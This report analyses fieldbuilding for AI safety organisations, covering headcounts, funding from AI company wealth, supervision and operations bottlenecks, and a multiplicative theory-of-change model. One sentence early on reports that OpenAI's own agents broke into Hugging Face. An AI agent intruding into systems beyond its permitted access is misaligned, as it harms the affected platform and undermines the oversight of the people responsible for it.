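# Fieldbuilding to strengthen AI safety organisations: the theory of change and the evidence

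## AI safety organisations and what fieldbuilding means

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, above all the catastrophic harm that very capable systems could cause if people misused them or developers lost control of them. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them (interpretability) and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. Governance work covers laws, standards, company policies and agreements between states. Technical and governance work are the field's direct work, while fieldbuilding, which funders often call capacity building, is work to enlarge or strengthen the field itself.

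One branch of fieldbuilding tries to help AI safety organisations do more by finding them people, helping them hire, and supplying management and operations (finance, legal, programme and office work). Its backers think it indirectly lowers the risk from AI. Judging that claim requires some idea of what these organisations are, how few people work in them, and how much money may soon reach them.

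### Who does the work

Some AI safety organisations are nonprofit research groups, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI brought Redwood in as an outside investigator after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Other organisations are think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which does policy research. GovAI also runs a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term programme of mentored work for people who want to enter the field.

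Governments have their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous properties before release. Founders Pledge (2026), which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, points out that the institute and its American counterpart depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. AI companies also employ safety teams, such as the interpretability researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which was set up by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and also gives to global health and animal welfare. University research groups do a lot of technical work too, often without calling it AI safety, which makes the field's size hard to measure.

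### How many people there are

The number of people working full time on reducing the risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find and estimated that they had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in total. Roughly 600 did technical work, at 68 active organisations, and 500 did non-technical work, at 45. For 2022, he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff.

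McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. Some of the counts are too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed, and complained that many Chinese groups were missing. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Apart Research appears on the technical list twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

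The number of safety staff at the AI companies is the biggest uncertainty. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working on safety at four companies, or 3.4 percent of their workforce, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's figure for OpenAI is 25, including both technical and governance staff. The two may well define safety work differently, but the difference at OpenAI alone equals about a sixth of McAleese's total.

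No one seems to have made a new count in 2026. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) extended McAleese's growth curve to May 2026 and got about 1,400 people. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low, because the 2025 count had missed company staff and academics. So the field had well over a thousand full-time workers in 2025 and has more now, but any more precise figure would be a guess.

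The figure of 1,100 also includes both direct work and fieldbuilding. McAleese's lists include 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, which are both fieldbuilding organisations, and 15 at Coefficient Giving, listed under its old name. Other fieldbuilding organisations do not appear.

### What counts as fieldbuilding

80,000 Hours describes fieldbuilding as "developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety". Its examples include fellowships, university groups, coworking spaces, podcasts and grantmaking. This report uses a slightly wider definition, in which fieldbuilding is work that adds to a field's people, organisations, shared knowledge or infrastructure, as opposed to the field's direct work. The definition includes organisations because a field can gain many people without its organisations getting better at using them.

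People often use "fieldbuilding" for three different aims without separating them. The first is to bring in new people. University reading groups do this, as does the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and pays them to work in newsrooms. The second is to strengthen existing organisations, for instance by recruiting an operations lead for a think tank or training a research group's managers. The third is to build infrastructure that many organisations use, such as a shared office or Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants.

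A programme can succeed at the first aim while the organisation running it struggles to hire. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month policy fellowship, and 80,000 Hours reports that one round drew thousands of applications. When IAPS looked for someone to help run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified applicants. There is a similar imbalance across the field. Kairos and Constellation, which both run fieldbuilding programmes, estimate that around 2,000 research fellows will go through training in 2026, but only about 300 fellows of other kinds. The research fellows alone would outnumber everyone in McAleese's count, and each one who stays in the field will need a post and, at first, a supervisor.

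Five bodies come up again and again in discussions of fieldbuilding:

- MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, is a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.
- BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, which have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and helps its students find work in the field.
- Kairos supports the organisers of university AI safety groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship, and runs SPAR, a remote programme of research mentorship.
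- Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley, California, that houses AI safety organisations and individual researchers and runs the Astra Fellowship.
- 80,000 Hours offers career advice, a podcast and a job board.

Four of these mainly bring people into the field, and Constellation mainly provides infrastructure. All of them also help existing organisations, but none has this as its main purpose.

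The definition is hard to apply to some organisations, such as research groups that train their own interns. Redwood Research has run both machine learning bootcamps and internships. One student who did both later led Harvard's student AI safety group and then joined OpenAI. When Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in or near the field in 2023 about what had shaped their careers, nine named Redwood, unprompted, among their top four influences, and seven named one of its bootcamps. Redwood is a research organisation, but some of its work also built the field. 80,000 Hours allows for this overlap, noting that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students if they take mentoring seriously.

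Activities are easier to classify as direct work or fieldbuilding than organisations are. The interns' research is direct work. Their training is fieldbuilding to the extent that it makes them more useful anywhere in the field. A rough test is whether the group would still offer the training if every intern were certain to leave at the end. If it would not, the internship is ordinary recruitment. Everyday management, such as a think tank hiring a better finance director, is not fieldbuilding for the same reason, since it improves one organisation. A service that finds finance directors for twenty think tanks does count as fieldbuilding.

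A job board is hard to classify for another reason, since it neither trains nor persuades anyone. It is shared infrastructure that gathers vacancies from many employers in one place, so that candidates and employers spend less time searching. An employer's own careers page lists only that employer's vacancies, and nobody would call it fieldbuilding. A board's effect on the field depends on who uses it. A newcomer who takes a listed job adds a person to the field, while someone who moves between AI safety organisations leaves the headcount unchanged and can at most end up in a job that fits better.

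Public communication can also be either fieldbuilding or direct work. 80,000 Hours counts *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and its own podcast as fieldbuilding because they are often a person's first contact with the subject. A video or essay that aims to change what voters or ministers decide is direct work, even if some of its audience later apply for jobs in AI safety.

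### The money, and whether organisations can use it

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, called efforts to reduce the risks from AI "profoundly underfunded" in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. Its capacity-building team, which funds fieldbuilding, gave away over $150 million in 2025, or nearly $14 million for each of its 11 staff. Those staff make up about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. The team's grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and 80,000 Hours.

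Funding has since grown. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads an AI team at Coefficient Giving, expected the organisation's main funding partner alone to provide about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026. He also said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments.

The reason is the value of the AI companies. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, which, according to Stan, he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026)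 reports comes to $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake that *From Carnegie to Claude* (AFP, 2026) estimates is worth around $70 billion. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of that company, or about $130 billion, as *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported in October.

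Much of this money is still some way from reaching any AI safety organisation. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Gamboa (2026) noted in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* that the company's fund needed shareholders' approval after the listing, and critics regard such pledges as a way of buying goodwill. The fund is also not meant chiefly for AI safety. Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including work on the effects of AI on jobs.

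A small share would still change the field's finances. Pollard cites a rough estimate of at least $37 billion a year in new giving, and 1 percent of that is $370 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave in 2025. But the money might not come. The first question in Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), written for a strategy meeting, is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One participant shared Claude's estimate of 10 percent and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the field's older donors also have much of their wealth in AI, so they might not be able to make up the loss.

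If the money does come, even $1 billion a year would amount to more than $700,000 for each of the 1,400 people in the field, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grants. This estimate is crude, since grants also pay for computing and for people from outside the field, but the current staff of existing organisations clearly could not absorb tens of billions. Someone would have to found new organisations or make the existing ones much larger.

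People close to the grantmaking disagree about what currently limits it. Muehlhauser blames a shortage of grantmakers and says that making one fewer hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter who sometimes makes grants for another funder found this puzzling and named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well. Muehlhauser answered that a group may have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, because the extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for returns, or because its staff have not had time to look at the request. Both could be right, because the five grants would total $50 million, a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI that year, and finding good uses for that amount doesn't show that there are good uses for $5 billion.

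In response, Coefficient Giving's staff now identify gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them, as well as considering proposals. Recruiting founders this way takes far more of their time per dollar granted than answering applications. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

How easily a charity can absorb a windfall depends a good deal on what it does. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has also been preparing for AI money, Pollard reports. One obstacle was that recipients need phones, which cost about $15 each, so it raised investment to build a supply chain for them. An AI safety group with ten times its present budget would need researchers and people able to supervise them, who take years to train. Government institutes don't depend on donors but face much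 the same problem. Founders Pledge describes the American, British and European bodies as small teams that need to grow quickly.

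## What organisational capacity is and what limits it

How quickly such a team can grow depends on its organisational capacity, which is how much useful work it can do at a given quality with the staff, management, systems and money it has. Writers on nonprofit management generally use "capacity" in this broad sense. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (80,000 Hours, 2018) separately lists funding, operations (how far a field can deliver its programmes at scale) and management (how well it can make and carry out plans with the resources it has) among the things a field can run short of.

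Capacity differs from headcount, budget and output. A think tank that hires ten graduates has more staff, but it may publish less if its two directors spend their weeks answering the graduates' questions. A research group can win a large grant and take years to find anyone worth spending it on. Output is closer to capacity, but a group can publish a lot in one year by exhausting its staff. Capacity can fall while headcount and budget stay the same, because people leave and take what they know with them. Linnik and Ismaili, who were trying to move into non-research work in AI safety, heard about one such case in the interviews for *AI safety is maturing* (2026). An interviewee had worked at a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how it had made its decisions, and had to piece the history together by asking former staff.

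### A model of the binding constraint

An organisation's binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits its output, so adding more of anything else changes little. A factory with 40 wheels and six engines can build six cars, and buying more wheels won't let it build a seventh. Economists describe this kind of production with a Leontief production function, in which output equals the smallest of several quantities.

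Suppose a research group measures its output by the number of junior researchers' projects it can run well, with one project per junior. It has *J* suitable junior applicants and *S* senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors. It also has *L* operations leads, each of whom can handle the pay, contracts and equipment of 15 juniors, and enough money for *M* junior salaries. Then:

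output = min(*J*, 3*S*, 15*L*, *M*)

In an invented example, the group has 40 applicants, four senior researchers, one operations lead and money for 20 salaries, so it can run min(40, 12, 15, 20) = 12 projects. The table shows the effect of adding people, assuming that a funder pays separately for any extra supervisor or operations lead and that the group fills new places from its waiting applicants.

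| Change | Applicants | Supervision places | Operations places | Salaries | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| One more junior applicant | 41 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| One more supervisor | 40 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| One more operations lead | 40 | 12 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Two more supervisors | 40 | 18 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Two more supervisors and one more operations lead | 40 | 18 | 30 | 20 | 18 |

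Hiring another junior or raising more money would not let the group run more projects. Hiring one more supervisor would add three projects, but a second would add none, because operations would then be the constraint. Hiring an operations lead at that point would add three projects, though it would have added none at the start. If the group then found a seventh supervisor, it could supervise 21 juniors but pay only 20, so money would be the constraint.

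An operations lead can also help in a way that the table leaves out, by freeing senior researchers to supervise more people. Suppose the four seniors spend part of each week on contracts, visas and recruitment, and a new operations lead takes over enough of this work for each of them to supervise a fourth junior. They can then supervise 16 juniors instead of 12, so the operations lead has added four projects, one more than a new supervisor would. The benefit depends on how much time the seniors were losing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, spent more than 95 percent of their working time on research because they had a good operations team. Another operations lead there could have freed less than 5 percent of their time.

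Real constraints are less rigid than the model's. A senior researcher can take on a fourth junior and give all four less attention, which is why the definition of capacity has to mention quality. 80,000 Hours pointed out that shortages are a matter of degree, and that donations usually still help a field whose main problem is finding people with a certain skill. An organisation can also lack two things at once, such as specialists and money, if its plan is simple and needs little management but many expensive specialists. The model also covers only a single moment. Some juniors become supervisors after a few years, so a group that saves its seniors' time by refusing to train anyone will have fewer seniors later.

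Many job applicants in 2018 were puzzled by how organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways of doing good and from which much of AI safety grew, were hiring. Leaders of these organisations had told 80,000 Hours that they would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, yet the organisations grew slowly and turned away people who looked qualified. The model does help to explain this. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) gave several reasons. Most of the groups had fewer than 30 staff and could absorb only a few newcomers a year, because each one needed training and took time to earn colleagues' trust. If a group has three places to fill, a better candidate for one of them is worth a lot, but a fourth good candidate adds very little. One commenter suggested calling this an "organizational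 capacity bottleneck", since the organisations had enough applicants but could not use more of them.

### What employers report

A shortage of supervisors is also the main finding of the most detailed recent study of employers. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, mostly about technical work. They said there were many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, even where there was money for salaries. Employers who can't spare the time to train anyone therefore look for people who can work independently from the start, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust.

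Some larger, well-established organisations were an exception. Teams there had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring, so outside recruiters and training programmes could not have helped them.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* covers research, policy and communications, mainly at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. The hiring managers said they struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks from AI. They would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere in place of experience in AI safety, which few people have.

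In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations answered questions about hiring. They had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff (senior aides who help a leader run the organisation), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Several also said that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, could be ready for a job outside technical research after a single course or fellowship. These leaders seem more open to newcomers than those MATS interviewed, perhaps because the MATS interviews were mostly about technical research. But 80,000 Hours published the results in a newsletter, without the wording of the questions, the response rate or how many leaders named each profile, so it is hard to tell how far the two disagree.

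The widest review is by Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, who gathered what people had published on the subject over about three years and interviewed five senior operations professionals. Żurek concluded that the shortage varies a lot by role:

- Junior researchers are plentiful. Senior researchers who can supervise them are scarce, and research managers especially so.
- Organisations can usually recruit for "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from outside the field. "Soft" operations, such as running a fellowship, usually require knowledge of AI safety and its organisations.
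- For senior operations posts, employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but "the market mostly offers well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors".
- Information security specialists are in demand at AI companies and also in government, but few programmes train them for AI safety.
- There is almost no public information on what policy organisations need, and no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

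### What the vacancies show

Żurek also studied 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies listed on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, using the board's own tags for the skills each job required. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. Research was the most common tag, at 43 percent of vacancies, followed by policy at 24 percent and software engineering at 21 percent. About 19 percent were tagged for operations, but until mid-2024 that tag also covered strategy jobs, and a rough correction lowers the figure to 15 percent. Another tag, management, appeared on 14 percent.

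The skills most in demand vary by employer and role. At the AI companies, nearly half of the 645 vacancies were tagged with information security. Of 349 leadership posts, 52 percent were tagged with management skills and 36 percent with operations, but only 9 percent with research. A field that trains mostly researchers therefore trains few people for leadership posts, though the tags record only the main skills and an employer may still expect a director to understand the research.

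These figures measure demand, not shortage. Research leads the list, even though junior researchers are the one group that everyone agrees is plentiful. Identifying a shortage would also require data on how many suitable people applied and how long each post stayed open. The board also misses jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior ones, and one advertisement may cover several posts.

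AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined the seniority of 69 open roles, taken directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 percent, or about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Forty-six percent had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 roles gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four years.

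This is what we would expect from the supervision limit, but it isn't proof. Most of the roles without a senior title didn't indicate a level, so some may have suited beginners. The sample covers only the eight organisations whose hiring systems have a public feed, which are a small part of the field. Employers might also advertise few junior jobs because they recruit juniors from fellowships. Still, four openings is very few compared with the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026, even if the rest of the field has ten times as many.

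### The shortage of grantmakers

Many AI safety organisations get their money from a few grantmakers, so a shortage of grantmakers can leave an organisation short of money even when the field's donors have plenty. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and others in related roles would raise it to between 70 and 90. In his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly, even though they probably deserved funding.

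Some readers of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser's appeal for applicants, were not convinced. One divided the 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations of typical size, which didn't sound like too much work. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that it would be better to count the people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. The commenter answered that this could count nearly everyone as waiting for a grant.

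Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline for the hiring round because it had too few applications, but a commenter later posted a rejection email for the same jobs that mentioned more than 1,500. Both can be true if very few applicants came near the standard that Coefficient Giving wanted. Muehlhauser said that it often hires fewer people than planned because too few candidates are good enough, and that it can take on only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, therefore seems to have the same supervision problem as the groups it funds.

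Several commenters asked why it didn't lower its standard or hire managers first. The answer depends on how much is lost by leaving a post empty. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If nobody takes the job, someone can still grant that money the year after, so only the value of spending it sooner is lost. That loss is large if the next few years will decide how AI turns out, and otherwise modest. There may also be a limit to how fast funders can grow. Żurek notes that the funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, while Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled, and guesses that neither could have grown much faster without losing quality.

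### Whether there is really a shortage

The four employer studies have many findings in common, but they are not independent. Three are surveys, which covered about 70 people in total, and some organisations may well have taken part in more than one. The fourth, Żurek's review, relies heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, as Żurek acknowledges, so it is not separate confirmation of what they say. Nobody seems to have checked earlier findings against later events. When a reader asked how well the 2024 version of the MATS study had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't expressly assessed this.

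Most of these organisations also offer a remedy for the shortage they describe. BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers was a lack of knowledge of the field, and recommended its own free 30-hour course. 80,000 Hours directed readers to its job board, and Muehlhauser was advertising jobs on his own team. Linnik and Ismaili began with the idea of a fellowship for generalists (people in non-research roles such as operations) and warned that this might have affected how they weighed the evidence. The MATS result is more credible than most in this respect, because MATS trains junior researchers and has little to gain from reporting that employers cannot absorb them.

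Not every employer struggles to find operations staff. Linnik and Ismaili approached about 20 organisations, and their first study draws on eight interviews, mainly with fieldbuilding and governance groups. The leader of a small, established research organisation told them that finding operations staff was not among its main challenges, since a personal referral had solved its latest difficulty. Linnik and Ismaili point out that referrals could be hiding a wider problem, because each organisation stops noticing it once its own vacancy is filled. Alternatively, the shortage may be confined to certain senior jobs at certain stages of growth, in which case a general programme for generalists would target the wrong jobs.

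AI safety jobs attract plenty of applicants. Linnik and Ismaili's follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), draws on 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special projects job. A hiring manager said each round usually brought at least 20 people who looked ready to advance immediately. Yet posts stayed empty for months. Either most of those 20 were less suitable than they looked, or employers are turning down people who could do the work.

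Low pay may also explain why AI safety organisations struggle to fill some jobs. If an employer can fill a job by offering a higher salary, the problem was the salary rather than a lack of people. The employers BlueDot spoke to cannot match what large technology companies pay, and some employers cannot choose to raise their salaries. 80,000 Hours quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as saying that universities' fixed pay scales made it harder to get good project managers, because they could earn more in business.

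80,000 Hours argued in 2018 that higher pay would not solve the whole problem. Many of the people these organisations want care about other things more than money, and fairness may require an employer to raise everyone's salary to attract one person. If an organisation with ten staff on $100,000 each has to offer $110,000 to hire an eleventh, and gives everyone the same rise, its wage bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million. The new person therefore costs $210,000, about double the old salary.

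That can still be worthwhile. Over three years, the extra cost above an ordinary salary would be $330,000. In the 2017 survey by 80,000 Hours, the median organisation leader valued a recent senior hire at $1 million in donations over three years and a junior one at $250,000. On those figures, the rise would be worth paying for a senior hire but not for a junior one. The figures are shaky because leaders were valuing people who had already proved themselves, whereas a new recruit might not work out. But money was also scarcer then, and donors who now worry about how to spend billions should find higher salaries easier to afford.

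Higher pay, however, cannot quickly increase the number of people who know how to supervise AI safety research. In the short run, a nonprofit that doubles its salaries will mostly draw supervisors from AI companies, universities and other nonprofits, and the field as a whole gains only if they do more good in the new job. Better pay might bring new people into operations, since plenty of capable managers and finance staff work outside the field. None of the employer studies compares salaries with the time it took to fill each post, which would be a fairly easy way to find out how much pay affects hiring.

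### The operations shortage of 2018

The field has been through a similar episode before. In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, by Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda. The article relied on the 2017 survey and on the views of 12 people who had worked in operations, many in senior positions.

The survey gave the claim only moderate support. Leaders named the skills most needed at their own organisations and in effective altruism as a whole. 80,000 Hours added the two results together, giving operations a score of 23, the same as machine learning expertise. General research and management each scored 33, and good judgement combined with wide knowledge scored 41. The article's other arguments were that operations work gets little recognition, that the movement attracts more researchers and philosophers than organisers,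 and that operations becomes much more important as a team grows from five people to more than 30, which many groups were starting to do.

Effective Altruism Norway took the claim seriously enough to plan a training camp to find operations staff, and won a grant for it in March 2019. After more conversations with people in the field, the organisers decided to check what was holding organisations back, as Chung, Evjen and Ljønes (2019) explain in *An update on Operations Camp 2019*. They held nine interviews at eight organisations and drew up a list of 12 problems. Fourteen operations staff then voted on which were most pressing where they worked, and four more voted online. The top two, by a clear margin, were the lack of standard, documented procedures and the difficulty of keeping good staff. Hiring was not among the leading problems, and the organisers cancelled the camp.

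Their evidence was as weak as the evidence it replaced. The voters all had operations jobs already, so they may have noticed a lack of procedures more than a lack of staff. Chung and colleagues still thought recruitment mattered almost as much as they had supposed, but they now considered other problems more urgent. Still, the check cost little compared with a camp, and it revealed problems that recruitment alone would not have fixed.

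By 2020, 80,000 Hours had added a note to its article saying that more people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article itself. Several hiring rounds had gone well, employers were finding it easier to recruit from outside the movement, and there were fewer vacancies and more competition for each. Anyone who started retraining in 2018 might have finished just as demand fell.

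Then funding for effective altruism grew sharply, and the complaints came back. In an online discussion around the start of 2022, a recruiter at Coefficient Giving said that more than ten organisations or projects had recently told her they were struggling to hire skilled operations people who shared their aims. A manager who had recruited for fully remote organisations since around 2018 had never seen a shortage. He was getting more than 100 applications for each operations job, about ten of them from very strong candidates. He suspected that the struggling organisations were those that required people to live in San Francisco or London on a modest salary. Others thought the real shortage was of executives and chiefs of staff. Employers told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that good chiefs of staff were still hard to find.

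## The causal chain from a fieldbuilding project to lower risk

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an activity should lead to its final goal, and the assumption behind each step. Writing one out makes these assumptions easier to spot before anyone has spent much money. For Effective Altruism Norway's planned operations camp, the steps were roughly that people would attend, learn operations skills and find jobs, and that their new employers would then get more done. Effective Altruism Norway cancelled the camp because it came to doubt one assumption behind the plan, that organisations were mainly short of recruits.

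### Seven premises

For a project that strengthens AI safety organisations, the final goal is a lower risk of catastrophe from AI. The project achieves this only if all of the following are true:

1. The organisations' work lowers the risk.
2. A shortage of something, such as managers, limits how much of that work they do.
3. The project supplies what is short.
4. The organisations would not have got it anyway.
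5. They turn it into good work.
6. The work comes in time to matter.
7. The project's side effects do less harm than the work does good.

Some people in the field doubt that its work lowers the risk at all. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that critics think AI safety has done more harm than good so far, by drawing attention to AI's economic potential or by making the subject look like a liberal cause. A commenter on Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) wrote that applied safety work at the big companies had made almost no difference, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2, if scaled up to superintelligence, was about as likely to be safe as anything Anthropic was making. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied only that Anthropic's safety work was worth more than nothing.

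A better reply is that fieldbuilders can choose what to support. 80,000 Hours says that many critics of mainstream AI safety have done valuable fieldbuilding for the kinds of work they believe in. But this reply only applies to projects that control where their effort goes. A recruiter can decide which think tanks to work for, but the people running an open online course have little control over where its graduates end up.

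The evidence for a shortage of people is mixed, and the field might be short of good ideas instead, in which case new staff would have little useful work to do. Kidd disagrees and lists research programmes that could take more people, such as AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. He adds that if ideas are scarce, most of the people who could supply them are still outside the field. This second point is a good argument for recruiting original thinkers, but a weaker one for recruiting people to carry out existing plans.

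Programmes may also produce the kinds of people they know how to train, regardless of which kinds the field lacks. 80,000 Hours reports that most of the university organisers in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship have gone on to pursue research, even though their experience suits them to fieldbuilding. But programmes can change course. By April 2026, Kairos had concluded that the field had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers, and it has since adjusted its programmes. MATS has added a track for founders and fieldbuilders.

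A fieldbuilding project that finds the best candidate for a job makes a real difference if that candidate is much better than the second best. If the two are about equally good, the project mostly changes who gets the job. 80,000 Hours argues that the gap is often large, even when a job attracts hundreds of applicants, because few applicants usually have what the employer wants and those few tend to get several offers.

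Even a good recruit may achieve little without a capable manager. The employers whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 warned that growing too quickly could overwhelm the people supervising newcomers. One solution is to first recruit people who make their colleagues more productive. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a researcher who moves into research management and shapes dozens of projects instead of running one.

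Timing and side effects raise larger questions, which come after a closer look at how the premises combine.

### The chain as a product

Because every premise has to hold, the effect of a project is closer to a product than to a sum. One way to write it is:

net benefit = *r* × (*N* × *b* × *c* × *q* × *t* − *h*)

- *r* is how much one year of good work by one person lowers the risk.
- *N* is the number of years of work by the people the project places.
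- *b* is the share of those years spent in posts where a shortage really limits output.
- *c* is the share of the contribution that would not have happened without the project.
- *q* is the quality of the work, where 1 is what a well-managed person would produce.
- *t* is the share of the work that comes early enough to matter.
- *h* is the harm from side effects, measured in the years of good work needed to make up for it.

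Suppose a small recruitment service places 20 people who each stay for two years, so *N* is 40. The numbers here are invented. A shortage limits output in half the posts (*b* = 0.5), and 30 percent of the contribution would not have happened anyway (*c* = 0.3). Management is decent but stretched (*q* = 0.75), and four-fifths of the work comes in time (*t* = 0.8). The product is 40 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 3.6 years of useful work. If employers also lose 0.6 years of senior staff time interviewing unsuitable candidates from the service, the net gain is 3 years.

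The 40 years of employment therefore produce three years of extra useful work, which may still be worthwhile. If the service has two staff who would otherwise have spent the year on good direct work, it has replaced their two years of work with three. The table shows how the result changes when only *c* varies.

| Share that would not have happened anyway (*c*) | Useful years before side effects | Net useful years |
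|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0 |

If *c* is 10 percent, the two staff would have done better to do direct work themselves. They need *c* to be about 22 percent to break even, but they couldn't learn whether it is from the service's own records, because the service places 20 people in every row of the table.

Errors in the estimates also multiply. If *b*, *c* and *q* are each estimated at twice their true value, the 3.6 useful years fall to 0.45, which is less than the time spent on interviews. If the organisations' work increases risk, *r* is negative, and a more effective recruitment service does more damage.

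The factors also depend on each other. If a post has been empty for a year, probably nobody else was about to fill it, which raises *c*. But it may have been empty because the organisation is badly run, which lowers *q*. The formula also leaves out later benefits, such as a recruit going on to train others. Picking a cautious number at every step makes the total too low. The formula is mainly useful for showing which number a project most needs to find out.

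An earlier scheme for "AI safety movement building" had three outcomes instead: contributors, contributions and coordination. Contributors are people who help AI safety, contributions are what they put in, such as hours worked or papers published, and coordination is how well their efforts fit together. The formula has no separate term for coordination, which is a gap. If two think tanks each use a new hire to produce an excellent briefing on the same bill, the second briefing may add almost nothing.

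The scheme, however, does not account for timing or for what would have happened anyway. It defines success as a state in which everyone with a comparative advantage in AI safety is working on it as efficiently as possible, and its suggested measures are mostly counts and surveys. A programme could improve all of these measures by recruiting people who were about to join anyway. The scheme does make clear that more contributors, working harder and better coordinated, will reduce the risk only if the field has good strategies, which in the formula means that *r* is positive.

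### The multiplier argument

The best-known case for fieldbuilding is more general. Asya Bergal (2026), a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, calls it the "multiplier effect argument". Bergal imagines someone who can spend a little time either on direct work or on persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. If the friend agrees, the persuader has almost doubled the impact of their own career.

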